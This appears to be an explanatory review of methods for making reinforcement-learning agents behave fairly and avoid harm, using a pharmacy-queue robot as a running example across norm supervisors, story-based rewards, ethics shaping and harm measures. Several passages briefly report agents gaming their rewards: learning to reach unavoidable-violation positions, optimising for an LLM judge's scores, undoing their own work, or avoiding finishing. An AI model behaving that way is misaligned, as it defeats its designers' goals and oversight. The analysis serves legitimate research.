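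|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The first norm cut ghost-eating by about 98% without retraining and left the share of games won almost unchanged. The score fell mostly because the agent could no longer collect points for eating ghosts. Checking the norms took about a millisecond on average. But the game gave the supervisor the exact position of everything on the board, and no shop would provide that information.

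### When every action breaks a rule

The supervisor did not prevent every violation, because sometimes Pac-Man had no permitted action. Neufeld and colleagues prove that under the first norm this happens only when Pac-Man is in a passage with a vulnerable ghost on each side or in a dead end with a ghost at the opening. Even standing still is a violation there, since a ghost may move into Pac-Man.

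In these positions the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". It scores each action by the number of norms it respects minus the number it breaks, and allows the actions with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas. When the agent can't avoid breaking a norm, the supervisor therefore tries to minimize violations, which is Nozick's moral goal applied to the agent's own acts. The score treats all norms as equal, so a robot that had to choose between rolling over someone's foot and breaking two rules about floor markings would roll over the foot. A designer who foresees the conflict can avoid this by ranking the rules in advance.

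She can also write rules for what to do after a violation. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that if Pac-Man ate a ghost, it had to do so while standing still. In a recorded position with no permitted action, the supervisor then allowed only standing still. Similarly, a pharmacy robot that is ahead of its turn might have to let people go past. Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic can't properly express an obligation that depends on a violation, which is one reason they preferred deontic logic to a shield.

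It would be better to avoid such positions. Yu and colleagues define the feasible set as the states from which at least one policy never breaks the constraint. A car moving too fast to avoid an obstacle ahead is outside the set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. For each state, their method estimates the worst violation still to come. Inside the feasible set, it maximizes return while staying safe, and outside the set it only tries to minimize the worst violation. Their analysis assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, which is more reasonable for a car's brakes than for a queue of people.

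The normative supervisor checks one step at a time, so it can approve a move that leads into a trap. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues added norms that declared certain places dangerous. In the last two rows of the table, those norms covered too much, and Pac-Man stopped eating ghosts and almost stopped winning. In the last row, the forbidden areas contained food that Pac-Man needed to win, so no policy could have both obeyed the norms and won.

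### What a blocked agent has learned

In the third row Pac-Man could still have won, since it doesn't have to eat the power pellets. The trouble arose partly because the new norm created more places where ghosts could trap it, and partly because the supervisor blocked actions without changing the policy. The policy kept choosing a direction the supervisor had blocked, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then stayed put until the ghosts moved or ate it. A pharmacy robot that learned to run its errand by cutting the queue has the same weakness. If a supervisor stops it from stepping past the person in front, its next choice may be to stand in the doorway, because its plan never included joining the back of the queue.

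Neufeld and colleagues suspected a further problem when they tried a norm that lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke this norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the permanent norm. They suggest that the extra points had taught Pac-Man to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. However, Pac-Man ate more ghosts partly because it was allowed to after the first one. The rise in violations, from at most 43 to 55, is small enough to be chance, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

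The natural remedy is to use the supervisor in training as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the theorem prover determines when to punish the agent, and a multi-objective algorithm balances those punishments against the goal. The paper reports that this worked whatever the size of the punishment. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also trains agents to minimise penalties for breaking norms. Its case studies include exceptions to norms, as well as obligations that arise after a violation.

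Both methods return to penalties and use written norms to determine when a penalty applies. An agent trained this way can learn to join the queue, but nothing stops it from cutting in if it has learned badly. A designer can cover both weaknesses by training the agent with penalties and keeping the supervisor on during deployment.

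## Third view: learn acceptable conduct from people

A designer can penalise or prohibit cutting in only after thinking of it. A pharmacy robot could also talk over the pharmacist, read a stranger's prescription aloud or block the entrance, and no designer will think of everything. Riedl told Vice that culture has no user manual, but that stories supply many examples of moral and immoral behaviour. Flood (2016), in *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*, quotes Riedl and Harrison's paper on what stories contain: social protocols, "examples of proper and improper behaviour", and ways of coping with adversity. On this view, the designer writes the goal reward and the agent learns acceptable conduct from people's stories and behaviour. A pharmacist who can't program could therefore help teach the robot by describing how a visit should go.

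### From stories to a reward

Quixote, the system Riedl and Harrison built, turns a set of stories about one task into a reward function. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe the steps:

1. **Cleaning.** People who describe the same errand use different words, leave out steps and make mistakes. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, so "she paid for the pills" and "he bought the medicine" might become one event. It discards sentences that fit no group, then works out the orders in which the events can happen.
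2. **The trajectory tree.** The program merges the cleaned stories into a tree. Stories share a branch for as long as their events agree and split where they differ, so each path from the root to a tip is one acceptable version of the errand.
3. **Matching.** The designer, or a language-processing program, links each event in the tree to an action or state in the agent's world.
4. **Reward.** An action that takes the agent to the next event in the tree earns a base reward multiplied by the event's importance, which is the share of stories that include it. Everything else costs 1 point.

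The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error. Its place in the tree is part of its state, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly by walking in and out of a building. Including its place in the state also lets the reward depend on what happened earlier, which a norm about queueing requires.

Harrison and colleagues point out that, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, Quixote doesn't try to reproduce every example it is given. The stories define a space of acceptable behaviour, and the agent looks for an efficient route within it.

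### Pharmacy World

The main test was a small grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind, which required a prescription. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing. The agent could buy what it needed or steal it, and stealing took fewer actions.

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) charted the errand's events and their permitted orders by hand. The chart generated 213 stories, which formed a tree of 827 nodes. They set the base reward at 10 and trained the agent for 200,000 episodes. The agent learned to get examined at the clinic, withdraw money, buy the strong medicine and go home. If the first examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak medicine. All three routes matched stories in the tree.

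The researchers wrote the stories and did the matching themselves, so the result shows that a reward built from suitable stories can keep an agent from stealing, but not that a program can get such a reward from stories people actually tell. The experiment also didn't include a queue, although Georgia Tech used waiting in line to explain the work to the public. The chart goes straight from arriving at the pharmacy to buying the medicine. Duffie (2016) reports in *Story Time*, an article for the US Office of Naval Research, that the team crowdsourced its stories and that the agent behaved properly more than 90% of the time over 500,000 simulations. But the Pharmacy World papers describe handmade stories and 200,000 episodes, and give no such rate.

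Harrison and colleagues also showed people replays of two agents at a time and asked which was more humanlike. They compared Quixote with an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home, and with a script based on how three people had played the game. In all, 83 people made 199 comparisons.

| Quixote against | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
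| Goal-only agent | none failed | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Goal-only agent | first failed | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Goal-only agent | both failed | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human script | none failed | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human script | first failed | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human script | both failed | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Viewers clearly found Quixote more humanlike than the goal-only agent, but humanlike conduct is not necessarily fair. When an examination failed, they found the human script more humanlike than Quixote because the script kept trying for a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote fitted in a trip to the bank. That trip wronged nobody. Pushing in front of other customers is unfair, yet it is perfectly humanlike. The votes are also noisy. When no examination failed, Quixote and the script did exactly the same things, yet 12 of 33 viewers called one of them more humanlike.

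### When a story doesn't match the world

Storytellers don't know what actions a robot can take, so some events in their stories will match none of its actions. To simulate this, Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree and retrained the agent. It still behaved acceptably unless they removed withdrawing money, buying strong medicine or buying weak medicine. In those three cases it stole, because the honest action no longer earned a reward and took longer than stealing.

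An event can also match too many actions. A program that matched events to actions by comparing word meanings linked "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing them and to picking them up, which in this world amounts to theft. Purchasing requires the agent to ask first, which loses it 1 point, so theft comes out 1 point ahead if both actions earn the same reward. The designer can weight each reward by how closely the action matches the event. But if a perfect match is worth 10 points, the purchase earns more than the theft only if its similarity score, on a scale of 0 to 1, is more than 0.1 higher.

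Queueing is especially prone to this problem because people leave out what seems obvious, and few would mention that they waited their turn. In the 8-step queue from earlier, cutting in returns 18 and waiting returns 12. Suppose we add a story reward for queueing. If nine stories in ten include the queue, the event is worth 9 points, so waiting returns 21 and the robot waits. If only half include it, waiting returns 17 and the robot cuts in. In the 15-step queue, even 9 points are too few, because waiting returns only 5 + 9 = 14. The incentive is much stronger if every story includes the queue, because the tree then has no branch that skips it, and a robot that pushes in also forfeits the rewards for all the later events.

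Quixote therefore works more like a penalty than a prohibition. In a comment reproduced in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that the system has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

### Ethics shaping

Stories also lack the detail to teach some tasks. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, doubt that they could teach driving, and use records of what people do instead. The people don't have to be doing the agent's task. Someone jogging or wandering through a shopping district also avoids knocking others over, and such records are much easier to collect than demonstrations of the task. The method assumes that most people behave ethically in normal circumstances.

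From these records the method estimates how likely people are to take each action in a given state. It compares that distribution with the agent's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*_agent(*a*) ln[*P*_agent(*a*) / *P*_people(*a*)]

*D* is zero if the agent and people choose alike, and grows as they diverge. But people and agents differ for many harmless reasons, so two thresholds limit when the shaping term applies:

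- The agent loses *c*ₙ*D* if it is likelier than people to take the action and people almost never take it (probability below τₙ). Wu and Lin give cutting in line and hurting people as examples.
- The agent gains *c*ₚ*D* if it is less likely than people to take the action and people nearly always take it (probability above τₚ). Their example is stopping for someone who is badly injured.
- In every other case the term is zero.

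Suppose 2% of customers would step past the person in front and 98% would wait, while the robot steps past 90% of the time. *D* is then about 3.2. The penalty shrinks as the robot steps past less often, and *D* is 1.27 when the robot is equally likely to do either. For waiting to be the preferred action, the penalty at that point must exceed the gain from cutting in. Ignoring the bonus for waiting, *c*ₙ must be above 4.7 in the 8-step queue and above 10.2 in the 15-step queue. The designer can identify the violation from the data but still has to choose how heavily to penalize it.

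Wu and Lin tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. A robot had to fetch milk from the opposite corner, earning 20 for the milk and losing 1 per step. There were 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforted it, and entering a quiet baby's square hurt it. Neither affected the goal reward, and 48,620 routes reached the milk in the minimum 18 steps. With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, with little effect on how fast it learned. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its whole route around the crying ones.

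Two driving tests followed, one in which the agent had to avoid injured cats on the road and another in which it had to pick up confused elderly people by driving through their positions. With shaping, the agent hit far fewer cats and rescued more people, without many more collisions, though it earned slightly less reward in the rescue test. Because the two tests called for opposite manoeuvres, the results show that the data influenced how the agent drove.

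However, none of these tests used data from real people. In the milk test, the "human" data came from a program that wandered at random and obeyed the two rules about babies with probability 0.95. The driving data came from simulated drivers that put avoiding cats first and avoiding collisions second. The assumption that most people behave ethically was therefore built into the data. The simulated drivers also shared the agent's goal of avoiding collisions, so only the milk test used the easier-to-collect data that motivates the method.

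### A prior learned from a comic strip

Quixote needs new stories for each task, and ethics shaping needs records of people in the same states as the agent. A general classifier of conduct would need neither. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) trains one on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The character in each sentence determines its label, so nobody has to annotate the 1,387 sentences. The paper calls the result a normative prior, a built-in leaning towards accepted behaviour that an agent can bring to a new task.

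Their best classifier labelled 90.8% of unseen sentences from the strip correctly, compared with 81.8% for 20 human participants. Without further training, it scored 74.1% on plot outlines from a 1920s writers' handbook and 65.0% on science-fiction summaries. Based on the published precision and recall, always choosing the more common label would have scored about 74% and 63%, so these two results are less impressive than they look. The classifier still separated the two kinds of behaviour better than chance, and training on some of the new material raised its accuracy to 83.8% and 87.4%.

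In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the classifier to train agents in three text-based worlds. Two of their methods multiplied the task reward by a rating of the action. The third, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the ratings to re-rank the agent's available actions at each step.

In a world where a superhero had to stop a bank robbery, the shortest route was to beat the informant and shoot the robber. The goal-only agent favoured that route, while the two multiplying methods almost always took the peaceful one. Policy shaping favoured the peaceful route less consistently. In a post office world, a clerk earned points for stamping forms and missed chances to earn some of them by helping people. Policy shaping produced far more help there than the multiplying methods, which produced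 almost none, but its score was about 40% of the best observed.

The formula explains much of that failure. Helping earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by any rating still gives zero. In the pharmacy queue, multiplication would discourage good conduct. Each step of waiting loses the agent 1 point, so a favourable rating of 2 would double the penalty for being polite.

The classifier's ratings were unreliable. On average, it rated annoying one's teammates as more likely to be acceptable than not, and walking south as more likely to be unacceptable. The ratings also depended on wording. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers describe each action in three ways and trained agents on each set of descriptions. With two sets, the superhero learned to behave well, but with the third it mixed good and bad conduct because the classifier had some of the labels backwards.

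### A language model as the judge of fairness

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) used the same classifier to fine-tune a language model. Al Nahian and colleagues report that the model then produced less non-normative text. In more recent work, a language model judges the agent. A large model has learned from far more human writing than one comic strip, and it can assess a whole episode instead of a single sentence.

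Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *FairMarket-RL*, tried this in a simulated market with two sellers and one buyer. After each round of trading, a language model receives a summary of prices, sales, profits and unmet demand. It returns two scores between 0 and 1: fairness to the buyer (FTB) and fairness between sellers (FBS). With one buyer, each seller's reward is

*R* = *r*_market + λ_buy *w*_B FTB + λ_peer *w*_P FBS × (the seller's share of units sold)

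Here *r*_market is profit minus penalties for unmet demand and unsold stock, and the *w* terms set the size of each bonus. The λ terms rise from 0 to 1 during training so that agents learn to trade before fairness counts fully. The buyer also gets the FTB bonus.

| | With fairness scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness to buyer | 0.88 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Fairness between sellers | 0.87 | 0.35–0.40 |
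| Demand | fully met in 92.1% of rounds | about 70% met |
| Balance between sellers | largest sales share 57% | one earns about 35% more |

The fairness scores in the first two rows come from the same language model that trained the agents. They show that the agents learned to get high scores from that model, and Jadhav and colleagues report no human ratings to compare the scores with. Profits and unmet demand are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's judgment.

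But the figure of 92.1% for demand met in full doesn't fit the described market. One seller starts with 8 to 25 units and the other with 10 to 30, while the buyer wants 20 to 50. If all three quantities are drawn uniformly, the sellers together hold enough stock in only about 56% of rounds, so no policy could meet demand in full more often than that. The reward formula is also odd. It gives a bonus for fairness between sellers but splits it in proportion to sales, so the seller with 57% of the market gets 57% of the bonus.

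FairMarket-RL also tests only outcome fairness, so it leaves open whether a language model can judge a queue.

### Common conduct and right conduct

Learning from people works only to the extent that what people commonly do is right. In an orderly pharmacy it mostly is, since nearly everyone waits their turn. Common conduct and right conduct differ in two kinds of case.

Some acts are right but rare. Suppose a woman at the back of the queue is struggling to breathe, and only 3 customers in 100 would give up their place for her. With τₙ at 0.05, ethics shaping treats giving up one's place as a violation. A robot that gives up its place half the time loses about 1.1*c*ₙ points each time. In Quixote, an event that appears in 3% of stories earns 0.3 points, less than the penalty for one extra step.

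Other acts are common but unfair. Suppose customers step round a man with a walking frame because he is slow to move up. If 96% of them do it and τₚ is 0.95, the robot earns a bonus for doing the same. If 30% do it, neither threshold applies and the shaping term is zero, so the robot still earns more goal reward by stepping round him.

Stories can do better than records of behaviour here, because storytellers dwell on unusual kindness and mark some conduct as bad. *Goofus & Gallant* labels an act by which boy does it, however rare the act is in life. Quixote loses this advantage because it weights events by frequency. Frazier and colleagues partly lost it when they tested their classifier on new material, because they asked labellers to consider whether each behaviour would be surprising in context. By that test, giving up one's place may seem stranger than stepping round the man with the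 frame. They also dropped sentences on which the labellers disagreed, 345 of 900 from the handbook and 355 of 800 from the science fiction, so the accuracy figures cover only the cases people found easy. The strip's norms are also American. Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining on other cultures' stories, but warn that swapping the labels would produce a model that favours bad behaviour.

Quixote has no such labels. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained it on 60 crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery, with the aim of making believable game characters. Success meant acting out a robbery that matched the stories' plots. An agent rewarded only for leaving with the money failed because it opened the till, took the cash and walked out without dealing with anyone. In every story, the robber deals with the teller or the police, and in one he shows the teller his gun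 and demands the money. The story-trained agents succeeded. The same procedure had produced an honest customer from stories about shopping, and only the designer's choice of stories made the difference.

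## Fourth view: count the effects on other people

A designer who collects stories or records of conduct still has to decide which of them the robot should imitate. According to the fourth view, she can judge conduct by its effects on other people. In this view, cutting in line is wrong because it makes others wait, and theft is wrong because it leaves the pharmacist poorer. If the reward measures such effects directly, she needs neither examples nor a list of norms. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, quote a similar point from an earlier paper on AI safety: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

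This view gives the right result in both of the cases where imitation fails. The robot should give up its place to the woman who is struggling to breathe because that helps her, even if few customers would do it. It should not step round the man with the walking frame because that delays him, even if many customers would. The view also works for the lunchtime queue, where a fixed penalty of 10 was too low. The robot gains more by cutting into a longer queue, but it also delays more people, so the total penalty rises with the gain if each person's delay is counted.

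### Harm as a shortfall

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer one. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated.

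To capture this difference, the definition compares a person's actual outcome with what the same person would have got under a default action *ā*:

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y'* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y'*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the agent's action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* the person's utility. The sum runs over the outcomes *y'* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the maximum, only outcomes in which the person would have been better off add to the harm. The expected harm of an action is the average of *h* over its possible outcomes.

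If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% of patients it kills would have recovered without it, and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. A harm-averse agent instead maximises *U* − *w* · *h*, where the weight *w* sets how much more a harm counts than a benefit. With *w* = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

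Richens and colleagues applied this objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With *w* = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Doses slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% with a 2% loss of benefit, or halve the harm with a 0.2% loss.

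These figures can't be calculated from trial data alone, because a trial measures how many patients recover with and without a treatment, but not what would have happened to a particular patient in the other group. In the two-treatment example, the figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered anyway and patients who would not. The harm would be 0.2 if only those who would have recovered anyway had the allergy, and zero if only the others had it. Survival rates would be the same in all three cases. The agent therefore needs a causal model of how each person responds, and the accuracy of the 90% figure depends on that model.

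Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no objective that scores only what actually happens, as an ordinary reward does, can reliably avoid harm. For each such objective, some change in the environment makes the best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common. In their example, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman named Alice. One option adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An agent that penalises variance never chooses it, and cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse agent never reduces her expected return. But when the harm-aversion weight *w* is 10, it still multiplies her investment by 20, which multiplies any loss by 20 too. It takes the safe $10 only when *w* is about 12 or more, so harm aversion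 also depends on a weight that a designer can set too low.

### Default action or default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the person ends up below the default utility;
- the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

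The default utility often depends on custom. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than if the diner had left one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects them. The default is the only difference, since the causes and the money are the same in both places.

The two accounts can disagree when a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is to prescribe the standard drug. The doctor did that, so the account by Richens and colleagues finds no harm. The account by Beckers and colleagues finds harm if the default utility is the patient's health before the prescription. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, not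 a standard of good conduct. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug, and then their definition also finds harm.

A similar question arises if the robot waits its turn and buys the last box of medicine, so that the customer behind it leaves with nothing. The robot has harmed nobody if the default action is to wait and buy one box, but it has harmed her if the default utility is that of a customer who gets her medicine. Both accounts leave the designer to choose the default.

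### Considerate agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues turn concern for others into a reward term. Their agent does its task first, and other agents then act in the world it leaves behind. In the simplest version, the agent gets its ordinary reward *r* until the last step, when it gets

*r* + γ*w* Σ P(*V*) *V*(*s'*)

Each *V*(*s'*) is the return that someone else could expect from the final state *s'*, and P(*V*) is the probability that *V* describes that person's aims. The agent therefore loses reward if it leaves others less able to do what they want. The weight *w* is a "caring coefficient". One variant replaces the average with the return of whoever is worst off. Another still counts losses relative to the starting state but gives no credit for leaving people better off.

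The main test was a small grid in which two agents each had to build a box, using a factory with a single key. When both acted at once, the results depended on *w* as follows:

| Weight on the other agent | Caring agent's return | Other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With almost no weight on the other agent, the caring agent leaves with the key. If it returns the key, it loses 1 point and the other agent gains 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first. It then loses 8 points and the other agent gains 8, so the total is the same whoever goes first.

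A high weight can also make the agent meddlesome. In another example, someone loses 20 points whenever a passer-by crosses her garden. An agent that weights her losses by 1 walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way.

Everyone's values are given in the grid, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain them elsewhere. They acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent penalized at the end of its task may avoid finishing. They prove that the agent does finish if every step gives it a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy always reaches the end. The pharmacy robot meets all of these conditions except the first, because it receives a reward of 20 for obtaining the medicine.

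### Guilt and envy

A caring agent adds up what happens to people, whereas an inequity-averse agent compares its own reward with theirs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapt a formula from behavioural economics. Agent *i*, one of *N*, receives

*U_i* = *r_i* − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r_j* − *r_i*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r_i* − *r_j*, 0)

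Both sums run over the other agents *j*. The α term subtracts points when others are ahead, and the β term does so when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe these terms as simple models of envy and guilt. Because rewards arrive at different times, they compare running totals in which each reward counts for less as it gets older.

They trained groups of five agents on two games in which each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills the river, and an agent earns nothing for leaving the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate in either game.

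Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five guilt-averse agents took on the cleaning, and the group collected a large harvest. But most of the group had to be guilt-averse, because selfish agents could exploit the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples by fining those who took too many. The agents lost a lot of reward to the fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because punishing an agent there doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

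Delaying either signal removed its benefit. This supports Hughes and colleagues' explanation that inequity aversion helps by penalising a selfish act long before the group suffers from it. However, the agents could see everyone's recent rewards, which wouldn't be visible for customers in a shop.

### Fair allocation without retraining

If a central program decides who gets what, the agents themselves don't have to care about fairness. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, leave each agent's training unchanged and adjust its bids afterwards. An agent's bid for an action is its *Q*-value, or expected return. The framework, called GIFF, replaces the bid with

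(1 − *w*)*Q* + *w*(Δ*F* + δ Δ*Q*_adv)

*F* is any measure of how fairly the agents' accumulated payoffs are distributed, and Δ*F* is the change in *F* if this agent alone receives what its *Q*-value predicts. The last term lowers the bid if, on average, giving the same resource to a rival would improve fairness more. The weights *w* and δ control how much these corrections affect the bid. The program then picks the combination of actions with the highest total bid that the available resources allow.

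Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for several common measures, the sum of the separate Δ*F* values is never larger than the true gain in fairness. They also prove that, within one round of decisions, raising *w* never lowers that sum. The first proof assumes that the *Q*-values are accurate and that no allocation reduces anyone's payoff.

In a simulation of 1,000 shared vehicles in Manhattan, GIFF spread trips more equally among drivers than an earlier method built for ridesharing, while providing the same overall service. It also worked with data on homelessness services, where the aim was to equalise different groups' chances of becoming homeless again. For 90% of the ways of grouping households, it could reduce the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, by 60%, though this usually raised the overall rate of households becoming homeless again.

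A third test resembles a queue. Four agents share one job for 100 steps, and each handover wastes a step. One agent could keep the job and earn 100, or the agents could swap constantly and earn 50 between them. The best fair plan gives each agent one long turn and earns them 24 each, or 96 in all. GIFF came close to this plan after a search over *w* and δ. The fairness score is the same whichever agent goes first, because all four end up with the same amount.

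### Cutting in leaves the total unchanged

In the pharmacy, the order matters even if everyone gets the medicine. Suppose six people stand ahead of the robot, and each of them needs one step at the counter, as the robot does. The robot saves six steps by cutting in, and each of the six people loses one. In general, if everyone takes time *s* at the counter, cutting ahead of *k* people saves the robot *ks* and costs *k* people *s* each. The change in total waiting is

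*ks* − *ks* = 0

A reward for keeping total waiting low therefore gives the same score to cutting in and to waiting. If the robot takes time *p* and the people ahead take *q* on average, the change is *k*(*p* − *q*):

| Robot's time at the counter | Robot saves | Others lose | Change in total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| 1 step | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Half a step | 6 | 3 | −3 |

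The term favours cutting in for a half-step errand, such as collecting a bag that the pharmacist has already packed. People sometimes let a customer with a quick question go first, and a written rule would have to state that exception. But the robot would cut in without waiting for anyone to offer.

No weight on other people's time makes the robot simply take its turn. In the one-step case, the robot scores 18 − 6*w* if it cuts in and 12 if it waits, so it cuts in if *w* is below 1. If *w* is above 1, it stops cutting in, but it also lets anyone who arrives later go ahead, because each swap delays it by one step and saves the other person a step, which it weights more heavily. At exactly 1, it is indifferent. The agents with the factory key changed places at the same weight, for the same reason.

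A defender can point out that people object to more than the delay. Cutting in angers the customers behind, and if it becomes common, nobody can rely on the queue. Even slight annoyance would break the tie in favour of waiting. But the customers are annoyed because they believe the robot broke a rule, so their annoyance depends on the norm and on their noticing the cut.

A better answer is to look at how the waiting is distributed, which depends on when we start counting. If we count from the robot's arrival, the seven waits are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps whether or not the robot cuts in. Cutting in only changes who waits how long. Kumar and Yeoh list impartiality, meaning that swapping people's names makes no difference, as a property that many fairness measures are designed to have. Every impartial measure therefore gives these two cases the same score.

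Suppose instead that each person's wait is measured from when they arrive, and that the customers arrived one step apart, with the robot last. If everyone takes their turn, all seven wait 6 steps each. If the robot cuts in, it waits 0 steps and the others wait 7 each. The total is 42 steps either way, but cutting in makes the waits unequal and raises the longest from 6 to 7. A measure of outcome fairness can therefore detect the cut without a rule about queues, provided the state records when each person arrived.

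A formula that detects the cut must also penalize it enough to prevent it. In Hughes and colleagues' formula, the robot gains 6 points by cutting in and loses 7β points to guilt for its lead of 7 steps over everyone else. The guilt penalty therefore stops the robot only if β is above 0.86. Hughes and colleagues got their best results in the apple games with β = 0.05, which would subtract only 0.35 points from the gain of 6.

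### Compared with what?

Researchers studying side effects have tried several baselines for measuring harm. The first is the state of the world when the agent starts. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the resulting "interference problem", in which the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing the world. For example, a pharmacy robot might keep new customers out of the shop. A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that, with this baseline, an agent may collect its reward and then undo its own work. The robot might deliver the medicine and then take it back to the shop.

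The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It removes the incentive to undo the task, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, in a method that penalises only negative effects. But doing nothing can also cause harm, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that the agent receives no penalty for side effects that would also follow from inaction. For example, a robot that has already pushed in at the counter blocks it whether it acts or stands still. The paper suggests following the road as a better baseline for a car, but adds that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

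In the pharmacy, the choice of baseline determines whether the robot queues at all. Suppose ten more customers arrive before the shop next empties. If the baseline is the robot's absence, joining at the back harms each of the ten by one step. Cutting in harms them and the six already there. Treating the harm-averse objective as the robot's goal reward minus *w* times the harm to everyone else gives the following scores:

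| What the robot does | Compared with its absence | Compared with joining at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 18 − 16*w* | 18 − 6*w* |
| Joins at the back | 12 − 10*w* | 12 |
| Lets all ten go first as well | 2 | 2 |

With its absence as the baseline, the robot cuts in if *w* is below 1. Above 1, it lets everyone go first, and if more than twelve people were coming it would go home without the medicine. If the baseline is joining at the back, only cutting in harms anyone, and the robot takes its turn whenever *w* is above 1. The same weight works in the 15-step queue, because cutting in there gains the robot 13 steps and costs others 13. (With a half-step errand the robot harms the others only half as much, so *w* has to be above 2.)

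This second baseline gives the right behaviour because it already contains the queue rule. To calculate the harm, the designer has to specify that a customer in the robot's position would have gone to the back. Counting the effects on other people was supposed to make it unnecessary to write down such norms.

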